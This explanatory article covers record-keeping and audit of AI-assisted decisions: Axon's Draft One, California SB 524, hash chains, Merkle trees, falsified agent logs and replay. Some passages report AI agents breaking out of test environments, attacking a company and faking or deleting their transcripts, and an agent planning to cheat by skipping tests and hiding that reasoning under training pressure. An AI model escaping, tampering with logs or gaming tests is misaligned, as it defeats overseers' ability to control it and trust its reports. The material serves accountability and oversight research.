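Agents create instructions that no person wrote. Suppose the nurse asks whether the patient needs to stay longer, and the assistant tells a second agent to "list evidence that she can manage at home", then bases its recommendation on that list. The nurse's question and the system prompt were both neutral, but the instruction that biased the answer existed only in a message between two programs. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording such messages, along with the intermediate states of subordinate agents and the way agents delegate work.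 They also warn that agents may run in parallel on machines whose clocks differ, so timestamps alone may not show which message came first. It would help if each message included the identifier of the message that prompted it.

### Draft One and the missing police drafts

Draft One, a product for writing police reports, shows how these losses can add up. Axon, a US company that sells Tasers and body cameras, launched it in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera but doesn't process the video. A variant of ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the draft, signs it and files it as a police report, which may influence whether prosecutors charge someone and whether a judge detains them.

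In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One, Axon's report-writing software, saved neither the first draft nor any later version. In departments that used another company's records system, officers pasted the text into that system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Nobody could then tell which sentences the software had written. If a report said that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the officer might have added it or the model might have inferred it from the audio. The model might also have treated a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" as agreement or a confession.

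An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

EFF also found that the audit logs recorded little beyond officers requesting drafts, signing the acknowledgement and changing the settings. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office could find more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for that wording. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, which had no such requirement, could not produce a list. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, Axon exported the data from its own internal tracking.

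*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) quoted Axon's reply that Draft One mirrored ordinary report writing, in which police save only the final, approved version and officers remain responsible for the content. Axon also said that an unalterable audit trail had recorded every use since launch, and that departments could now export usage reports. The usage reports answer one of EFF's complaints, but the comparison with ordinary drafts is weaker. When an officer writes every draft alone, a defence lawyer can ask that officer what changed and why. The lawyer can't cross-examine a model, so the AI draft is the best evidence of what the model contributed.

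Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's findings, describes a programme in which software compared drafts with final reports to see what officers had changed, so that Axon could improve the product. Police departments could leave the programme. The software removed personal details, and Axon could keep summaries of the edits for up to seven years. Those summaries would be little use to a defendant, but the programme shows that the comparison was technically feasible.

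Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a newer setting, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original AI draft. It saves the draft the officer saw before inserting it into the report, but none of the edited versions. The setting is available only in the United States. It is off by default so that departments can update their policies before they start storing drafts.

Draft One doesn't store one part of the user prompt, the extra details that an officer can type or dictate before the software writes the draft. Axon suggests treating these notes as an informal memo for the officer's eyes only. Draft One works them into the narrative, but the audit trail records only whether the officer supplied any. The notes can contain the most important facts in the report. If the saved draft says that the suspect reached for his waistband, and nobody mentions this on the recording, a reviewer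 can't tell from the draft whether the officer supplied the detail or the model invented it. Officers can also generate a draft from notes alone, without a recording, and those notes aren't stored either.

The audit entries that Axon describes don't include Axon's own instructions to the model either. Some of those instructions may come from software. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case Draft One Customized Rules* explains how the company derives a department's drafting rules from pairs of AI drafts and final reports. Axon deletes its working copies of the pairs within six hours and keeps the finished rules, without case numbers. A reviewer could read a rule but would struggle to find the reports that led to it.

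### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 524, which added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires police to disclose on a report that they used AI to write it, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are correct.

The enacted text of California's SB 524, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, requires police to keep only "the first draft created", for as long as the department keeps the official report. It defines that draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A law firm's summary, LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, says instead that police must keep all drafts and record who made edits. The discrepancy probably comes from an earlier version of the bill, available on LegiPlex, which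 covered every draft. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) quotes the president of a police lobbying group, who objected to the burden of keeping every version and was pleased that legislators had narrowed the bill.

The law also requires an audit trail that identifies, at a minimum, the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used for the report. It doesn't mention the instructions given to the model, so police can meet the minimum without keeping the officer's typed notes, the vendor's system prompt, the department's settings or the exact model version. In its July 2025 analysis, *SB 524*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told legislators that these systems make inferences from a prompt as well as from the recording, and gave "draft a police report" as an example.

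The first draft is still much better than nothing because, as EFF noted when the governor signed the bill, it lets judges and defence lawyers compare the software's text with the officer's. But a department could comply fully with the law and still be unable to say where the detail about the waistband came from.

The enacted law makes the police department responsible for the audit trail, whereas the version before the committee in July put that duty on the program. The department therefore has to check the vendor's settings. For example, one option in Draft One deletes saved drafts when the related recordings expire. A California department that keeps its reports longer than its recordings would break the law by using this option, and Axon advises such departments to leave it off.

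### What the person did with the answer

Comparing a first draft with the final report shows what changed, but not how carefully the officer checked the rest. The officer may have checked an unchanged sentence against the recording or may never have read it. Similarly, a nurse's click on "agree" doesn't show how carefully the nurse checked what they were agreeing to.

Draft One offers departments two ways to encourage careful reading, but neither is strong evidence that an officer read carefully. A department can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement by reordering sentences. An officer whose draft is already accurate still has to alter it. A department can also have the software insert absurd statements, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and block the report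 until the officer deletes them. Deleting them shows that the officer noticed obvious nonsense, but not that the officer would have noticed a plausible error.

One kind of audit entry is more useful because it records the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest. By default, Draft One does not write drafts for felonies or incidents that led to an arrest. A supervisor can therefore see when an officer entered a felony, failed to get a draft, changed the entry to a lesser charge and then got one. The finished report would not show that the officer had worked around the limit.

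Insurers could record similar behaviour. If the nurse asked the assistant the same question three times in different words, and accepted the third answer because it recommended discharge, a record of only the last exchange would suggest that the nurse had asked one fair question and received one clear reply. The insurer should also keep the recommendations that nurses reject, so that a reviewer can check whether nurses overrule the assistant mainly when it recommends more care.

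Records of when officers start and file their reports are also useful, but they are easy to misread. According to Techdirt, the criminologist Ian Adams used these times in a 2024 study of police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that officers who had Draft One were no faster than those who didn't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the study as the only randomised trial of the claim that such software saves time. The committee suggests that reviewing and editing the draft may take up the time saved on writing it. But start and finish times can't show whether officers spent that time checking facts or fixing the style.

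In the rehabilitation case, the nurse might have spent twenty minutes on the therapy notes before accepting the recommendation within ten seconds. A record of only those ten seconds would make the review look careless. The record should therefore include when the nurse opened each note, when the recommendation appeared, and when the nurse accepted it. Ideally, the nurse would also enter a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, so that a reviewer could see whether the assistant had changed the nurse's mind.

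## Proving that the record was not changed

Suppose the insurer does keep a full decision record. Eight months later, the family's reviewer receives a copy and has to ask whether it matches the record from day 12. The insurer has held the file all along, and changing one number could make its instructions look better.

AI agents, as well as people, might tamper with a record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated and found attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of what the agents had done.

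Engineers deal with this by making records tamper-evident, so a reviewer can detect a later change even though nothing prevents it. The techniques are inexpensive and mostly decades old, but they prove less than people tend to assume.

### Hashes

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function approved by the US standards institute NIST, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash (a collision). So a reviewer who has a trustworthy copy of a file's old hash can check whether the file has changed by hashing it again and comparing the two.

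The comparison only checks whether the file's bytes are identical. If the insurer's software exports the record with its fields in a different order, the hash changes even though the facts are the same, and the reviewer may suspect tampering. Brömme therefore recommends converting every record to one fixed format before hashing it.

### A chain of three entries

If each entry had only its own separate hash, somebody could remove an entry and its hash together. A hash chain links the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

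hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and hᵢ is the resulting hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a version that starts from a row of zeros.

Suppose the insurer's software did use the more damaging instruction, and the record for day 12 has three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

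| Entry | Content | Hash on day 12 | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt: "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" | 7c1e | d2a7 |
| 2 | The nurse's question and the assistant's answer, recommending discharge on day 14 | a94b | 51c6 |
| 3 | The nurse's agreement | 3f08 | e83d |

When the appeal arrives, somebody at the insurer changes "day 14" to "day 21" in the first entry, so that the discharge date looks like the assistant's own assessment of the patient. The reviewer recalculates the chain of hashes from the start. The edited entry gives d2a7 instead of 7c1e. Each hash is used to calculate the next, so the second and third hashes no longer match the recorded ones either, although nobody changed the text of those entries.

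The last hash is enough to check the whole chain. Kao proves that two different histories can't end in the same hash unless somebody has found a collision. Without a collision, if two chains of equal length end in the same hash, the last calculation must have had the same input in both, so they share their last entry and the hash before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier entry, back to the start.

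But the insurer holds the whole chain. After editing the first entry, it can recalculate all three hashes and store d2a7, 51c6 and e83d in place of the originals, and the reviewer will find no mismatch. This takes almost no time. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library, reports about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. That is 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list, but an insurer could still rewrite a million entries in under half a minute.

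Changes at the end of a chain can also go undetected. If the insurer deletes the last entry, the nurse's agreement, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. In some designs, each entry stores only the hash of the previous one, so no hash covers the text of the newest entry. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited a 10,000-event log at ten positions, and a chain of this kind detected every edit except the one to the final event.

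### Putting the last hash out of reach

The remedies all depend on something the insurer can't rewrite.

A digital signature uses two keys, a private one for signing and a public one that lets anyone check the result. If the logging software signs each hash, an intruder or employee who lacks the private key can't produce a convincing false chain, but the insurer can if it holds the key. Cryptographers have reduced this weakness. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the history of these methods and reports that Schneier and Kelsey designed logs in which someone who takes over a computer can't secretly alter entries made before the break-in. The reviewer also needs to get the public key from an independent source, because a forger could supply a matching key along with the forged signature.

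For a trusted timestamp, the insurer sends the hash 3f08 to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service learns nothing about the patient. Haber and Stornetta proposed the idea in 1991, and a technical standard now governs the format. Racioppi (2026) explains in *Mandato* that in the EU, a "qualified" timestamp from an approved provider carries a legal presumption of integrity. The timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not when it was created. An insurer that invented a record on day 13 could get a valid timestamp for it that evening.

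The insurer can also publish its latest hash or deposit it with an outsider, such as a regulator or an appeals body. If the outsider received 3f08 on the night of day 12, comparing it with the rewritten chain's final hash, e83d, reveals the change. The outsider has to store only 64 characters a day. A much larger version already runs on the web, where the Certificate Transparency scheme keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

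Publication also makes it harder to keep two versions of the record. An insurer could maintain one chain for its regulator and another for the courts, each internally consistent. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this, they could detect the second version only by comparing it with hashes deposited externally.

However, entries are unprotected until the next deposit. If the insurer deposits a hash every midnight, somebody can edit the afternoon's entries at 6 p.m. without leaving a trace. Racioppi acknowledges this gap and suggests depositing hashes more often or having a second party sign as well.

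Bindschaedler and colleagues favour posting the hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so that two organisations in a dispute can check a record without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on whom to trust. Health insurers have regulators who could name a depositary, so a blockchain would probably add little for them.

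### Finding one entry among a million

A plain chain makes it awkward to check one patient's entry. To get from that entry to a deposited hash, the reviewer has to work through every later entry, most of them about other patients.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. The insurer deposits the root. To check the first of four entries, a reviewer needs only the hash of the second and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The reviewer hashes the first entry, joins the result to the hash of the second, and hashes the pair. The reviewer then joins that hash to the combined hash of the third and fourth and hashes again. The final hash should equal the root.

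Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give just over a million entries, so proving that one entry belongs to a set that size takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The reviewer can check the proof without seeing anyone else's medical details. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked a single proof in about 4 microseconds.

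The proof establishes that this entry is in the tree. It can't establish that the insurer has handed over every entry about the patient.

### Committing to a secret prompt

An insurer may object that its system prompt is a trade secret. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) showed how an organisation can keep a decision policy secret and still prove later that the policy hasn't changed. They use a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The insurer calculates a short code from its prompt and publishes the code, perhaps in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Nobody can work out the prompt from the code. If a court later demands the prompt, the insurer hands it over with an "opening key", and the court checks both against the published code. The check would fail if the insurer had replaced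 "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" with a neutral question.

Early publication also helps show that nobody designed the policy around a particular person. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that guesses what is in somebody's return and writes an audit rule to catch it. This would be much harder if the authority had to commit to its rules well before any returns came in. Similarly, an insurer that claimed the day-14 instruction was a standing policy would have to show that it had committed to the instruction before the patient's stay.

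A simple way to commit to a prompt is to hash it together with a long random number, called a salt, which the insurer keeps secret until it opens the commitment. The salt is needed because short texts are easy to guess. A journalist who suspected the wording could otherwise hash "Find grounds for discharge by day 1", "day 2" and so on up to 100, and find the match almost instantly. Records also contain many guessable values. Without a salt, a field that contains either "discharge" or "extend" has only two possible hashes, and a date of birth has only about 40,000. Each entry needs its own salt, or equal values would produce equal hashes and reveal which patients had the same answer.

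The insurer could still lose the salt or refuse to open the commitment. Kroll and colleagues point out that everyone would then know something was wrong, but not what, and that an oversight body might punish the insurer and assume the worst about the missing text. The insurer could also publish commitments to both wordings and later open the more flattering one. Each decision record therefore has to identify the commitment that applied to it, and the insurer has to deposit a hash of that record before anyone appeals.

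Kroll and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could convince the public that a committed policy, applied to committed inputs, gives the committed outcome, without revealing the policy, the inputs or the outcome. This is attractive for fixed rules but has proved harder to deliver for AI records. Beshane described a system with zero-knowledge proofs in an earlier paper, but removed them from the next version after finding that the released prototype did not reproduce the reported performance. The remaining signature proves that somebody vouched for a record, but not that a particular model produced the answer.

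### Four recent designs and their costs

Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, records each of an agent's actions in a chain, groups the entries into Merkle trees and posts the roots on a blockchain. Racioppi's Mandato sits between an agent and its tools, blocks any action that a signed authorisation does not cover, and logs every decision in a chain with external timestamps.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request writes the record. The service signs a receipt for the request, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and sends it to a public log. The organisation that runs the agent can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the service's key. Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI checks each request against a policy and returns a signed receipt that shows whether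 the record has been safely written to disk.

| Design | Who writes the record | Measured cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | The agent's operator | 0.048 ms per event, against 0.020 ms for plain logging; 512 bytes against 272; about $2.30 in projected fees per 100,000 events | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| Mandato | The operator's proxy | None yet; the target is at most 5% on top of a typical tool call, in 95% of cases | Entries suppressed before the next timestamp |
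| Sello | The service the agent calls | 0.45 ms to create a receipt and 0.28 ms to check it; 467 bytes | No service issues receipts yet; time to reach a public log not measured |
| RuntimeGuard-AI | The operator's policy checker | 0.14 ms for a signed record still in memory; 16 ms once it is on disk | An operator that signs two different histories |

These figures come from different machines and cover different steps, so they don't show which design is fastest. They do show that speed is a poor reason to leave records unprotected. A nurse who waits seconds for an answer won't notice another 16 milliseconds, and at that speed RuntimeGuard-AI could still save about 20 million records a day. The longer delay is worth accepting because if the software releases an answer before its record reaches the disk, a crash could leave the nurse with a recommendation that the reviewer has no record of.

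A more serious problem for an insurer is that these designs mainly record what an agent did, rather than what somebody told it to do. An event in Agent Flight Recorder covers eight matters, including the proposed action, any human approval and the sources consulted, but it has no field for the system prompt. A Sello receipt contains only hashes of a request and its result. Either design could protect a task specification, but only if the insurer included one.

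### False and missing entries

A matching hash proves that nobody changed an entry after the software hashed it. It does not prove that the entry was true, that no other entries are missing, or that the decision was right. For example, an unchanged copy of the instruction "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" would be strong evidence that the instruction was bad.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's scaffolding (the code around the model), then made the scaffolding falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the scaffolding had hashed the false version.

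Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography can't solve this. An agent that sends two approved emails and one unapproved email, but logs only the approved ones, produces the same log as an agent that sent only the two approved emails. Any test based only on the log must give the same result for both agents, so a pass can't show that either one sent only approved emails. Likewise, the insurer's chain would still be valid if the nurse had asked three times and the software had kept only the last exchange.

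Entries can go missing without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that requests were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs that used one company's model, yet those records all looked complete.

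Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting changes either. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. One of the better models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

The researchers were able to detect changes by keeping a second record that the scaffolding could not alter. They logged all traffic between the agent and the model, and the programs the agent started, then compared this log with the agent's own record in both directions. Anything missing from the agent's record was an omission, and anything that appeared only there was an invention or a rewrite. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations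 and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. All of these were short coding tasks, so the success rates may not carry over to an insurer's assistant, but the need for a second record surely does. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

An insurer that ran both logs could falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore also retrieved the model company's own copies of 708 requests and replies, and all of them matched the outside log exactly. In the rehabilitation case, zero data retention would leave the model company with no copies to compare. It could instead return a signed receipt for each exchange, with the time and a salted hash, and keep no text. If an outsider held the receipts and found three of them but only one exchange in the log, they would know that two of the nurse's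 questions were missing.

Even an honest witness can record only what it receives. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model. The log of the model's traffic then showed the same false pass as the agent's record, and only the test program's own log revealed the change. Similarly, if the insurer's software removed the patient's dizziness from a therapy note before sending it, the model company's receipt would match the shortened note. The reviewer would need the rehabilitation facility's copy to find the missing line.

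The family could also hold a receipt, such as a signed code on the letter that ended coverage, containing a record number, a time and a salted hash of the decision record. Beshane notes that a client with such a receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record. If the insurer then falsely claimed that no record existed, or produced an edited one, the family could prove it. Numbering the records also helps, because a deleted record leaves a gap. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes receipts in the form of QR codes, 94% of which remained readable after forwarding and similar handling. Checking them requires a secret key, however, so a signature that anyone can check would be better for a family. The *aiAuthZ* system can also erase an entry's contents without breaking the chain, which matters when the law requires deletion.

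Receipts can't show that an exchange took place if nobody issued one for it. Figuera adds that a service might collude with the agent's operator, and that a public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, each of them valid. Services also have little reason to issue receipts unless a customer or regulator insists.

A mismatch between two records also needs careful interpretation. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log passes every check and shows three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao doesn't conclude that the agent hid it. One well-documented exception disproves a claim such as "a nurse reviews every discharge", but confirming the claim requires an independent record of every discharge.

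## Running a past decision again

If the insurer's record of day 12 is complete and has passed every check, the family's reviewer can put the same question to the assistant hundreds of times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

In an exact replay, the reviewer runs the recorded task specification and checks whether the output matches the original word for word. In a statistical replay, the reviewer runs the same specification many times and counts how often the assistant recommends discharge. In a counterfactual replay, the reviewer changes one part of the specification, such as the instruction about day 14, runs both versions many times and compares the counts.

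Exact replay mainly tests the record. If the assistant reproduces a long answer word for word, the record is very probably complete and nobody has rewritten the answer. This does not show whether the advice was good, because a system can repeat a wrong output exactly, as Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti*. Exact replay is usually easy with a scoring system, because the same details entered into the same version give the same figure, but it often fails with a language model even when the record is perfect.

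### Why the same input gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The software normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. At temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest token, so the same input ought to give the same answer.

In practice, running the same prompt again often produces a different answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and more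 differences followed.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add those numbers can change the total. Imagine a computer that rounds every number to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds this to 1,240.

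A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. The nurse's question might share a batch with two other requests on a quiet evening and with fifty on a Monday morning. The server then adds the same numbers in a different order, and the probabilities shift very slightly. If two tokens were almost equally likely, the server may now pick a different one, and every later token depends on that choice.

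Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model produces an answer, differences between runs don't come from parts of the chip adding their numbers in whatever order they finish, although many engineers had blamed this effect of parallel computing. If the server receives exactly the same batch of requests, it gives exactly the same output. That doesn't help the reviewer much, because repeating the batch would mean keeping every other customer's request from that moment, which no insurer could or should do.

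The differences can affect conclusions as well as wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%. Each of those problems has one correct answer. The answer to a borderline question, such as whether a patient can go home, may change more easily.

### Making models repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the server adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the server was slower. A test job on a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement.

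Engineers have since reduced this slowdown considerably. SGLang, a popular program for running models, gained a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%. The mode also accepts a seed with each request, so repeating the input and seed gives the same answer even with random sampling.

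In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) still called the approach a poor fit for commercial servers, because one customer who needs a repeatable answer slows down everyone else in the batch. In its example, throughput fell by 56%. By June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, described building repeatable calculations into both training and use with little overhead. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the fast standard calculations and padded batches to a fixed size while the model generated answers. It handled 15% to 324% more work than a system with rewritten calculations. Detent, the November system from Xin and colleagues, adds only 4% to 17% to the standard time per token when tuned to the load.

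A setting called "deterministic" doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer, though. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, on two small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every kind of test, including those where the server split a long prompt differently or reused part of an earlier calculation. The tests compared the raw numbers behind each token, and tiny differences in those numbers often leave the words unchanged. An insurer that promises exact replay should still test it on its own model first.

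Even a well-tested system gives repeatable results only under fixed conditions. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to runs with the same model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between chips. An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines could preserve all of these, which would make exact replay realistic.

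An insurer that rents a model from another company has much less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that gives "(mostly) deterministic outputs". Each answer comes with a fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters how its servers are configured. According to an older OpenAI guide, this might happen a few times a year, and answers could occasionally differ even when the fingerprint matched. The fingerprint is still worth storing because, if it has changed since day 12, the reviewer knows not to treat a failed replay as a sign of tampering.

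### Changed tools and retired models

By the time of the appeal, the patient's file contains notes written after day 12, and the insurer may have revised its policy terms. The reviewer should therefore give the assistant the stored notes and search results rather than let it look them up again. In one of the reruns, the assistant may try to open a note it never opened on day 12, so the reviewer also needs a copy of the whole file as it stood that day.

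Tools change too. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version whose built-in tools had different names and edited files differently, and scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own software. If an insurer's decision records contained only the identifier of a prompt stored there, a reviewer might now be unable to find the wording.

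Even the settings in the record may no longer be available. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of Anthropic's programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes a temperature setting. A reviewer may therefore be unable to rerun a decision that was recorded with "temperature 0" using the same setting.

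The biggest obstacle is that companies withdraw the models themselves, often within a year or two.

| Model | Date of version | End of access | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
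| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 21 months |

Suppose the nurse's assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the nurse used it in early April 2026. The family's appeal, eight months later, would have arrived a few days after Anthropic retired the model. (Amazon and Google also offer Claude models on platforms with their own retirement dates, so the reviewer might still find a copy there.)

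Requests to a retired Claude model fail, which makes the problem obvious, but Google now automatically redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its release notes, but a reviewer who hadn't read them could run hundreds of replays on the wrong model. A name such as "gemini-flash-latest" is even less useful in a record, because Google pointed it to a new model in January 2026 and again in May.

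Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or legal problems, although its table shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An insurer could use the notice period to rerun every case already under appeal, but it couldn't know which other families would appeal later.

Some retired models may become available again. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise to run them for anyone, explaining that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, but the company hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.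 Neither statement gives a family the right to a replay, but a court or regulator could at least ask for one while the weights exist.

A newer model is a poor substitute for the original because models differ so much in how readily they follow a company's goal. If the reviewer tested the day-14 instruction on a model that mostly ignores such goals, the instruction would look harmless, whatever effect it had on the original.

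### Testing the day-14 clause

Suppose the original model is still available. The reviewer runs the recorded specification 200 times with the clause "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" and 200 times without it, changing nothing else. The reviewer runs the two versions in random order, so that a change to the server halfway through should affect both about equally.

In this invented test, the assistant recommends discharge in 124 runs with the clause (62%) and 36 without it (18%), a difference of 44 percentage points. Chance could account for some of that, and the usual formula for the standard error gives a measure of how much:

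√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 44 points, from about 35 to 53. With only 20 runs of each version, similar percentages would give an interval of roughly 17 to 71.

The clause therefore makes discharge advice much more likely for this patient, given this model and these notes. Because the reviewer changed nothing else, this conclusion doesn't depend on what the insurer meant by the clause or on anyone's memory of it.

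The 200 runs with the clause also serve as a statistical replay. In 38% of them, the assistant did not recommend discharge, so the nurse could easily have received different advice from the same instructions.

It is harder to show that the clause caused the one answer the nurse saw. The assistant recommends discharge in 18% of runs even without the clause, so the answer on day 12 might have been the same without it. With the clause, about 62 of every 100 runs recommend discharge. At most 18 of those would have done so without the clause, so at least 44 of the 62, or 71%, depended on it. Allowing for chance, that minimum could be anywhere from about 60% to 79%. The clause probably made the difference on day 12, but no number of new runs can confirm that.

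The replay also tests only the assistant. If the nurse had decided on discharge before reading the recommendation, the clause may have changed the advice without affecting what happened to the patient.

Replacing the clause with "Is further care medically needed?" might give a different figure from deleting it, so the reviewer should say which comparison produced the 44 points. Changing "day 14" to "day 21" would be a useful extra test. If the recommended date also moved to day 21, it would be hard to argue that the original date came from the patient's condition.

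A test that finds no difference can be misleading too. Suppose the policy terms supplied to the assistant also included an instruction to aim for discharge by day 14. Deleting the clause from the system prompt might then leave the advice unchanged, because the other instruction would be enough to produce it. The reviewer would have to delete both to see whether the instruction affected the advice.

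Finally, 400 runs on one patient's file are weak evidence of how the clause works as a general policy. It might have no effect on decisions about patients who are plainly ready to go home and a large effect on borderline cases. A regulator would need to repeat the test on many patients' records to find out.

### Whether a reasoning trace can replace replay

Replay takes effort and needs a model that still exists, but a stored reasoning trace can't fully replace it. The trace comes from a single run, so it can't show how often the same instructions would have led to discharge. It may also leave out whatever changed the answer.

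Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that the trace of one of OpenAI's agents revealed a plan to cheat during an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. An investigator with only the final output might have missed this. But Baker and colleagues also found that strong training pressure on the trace, such as penalising a model for reasoning about cheating, can lead the model to hide the behaviour. A trace with nothing suspicious in it may therefore reflect how the developer trained the model, which a reviewer will rarely know in detail.

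A trace that mentions the clause's influence is therefore stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If the trace from day 12 included "the instructions want discharge by day 14, so I need supporting notes", the insurer would struggle to claim that the clause had no effect. But the clause could still have determined the answer even if the trace covered only her walking and her wound.

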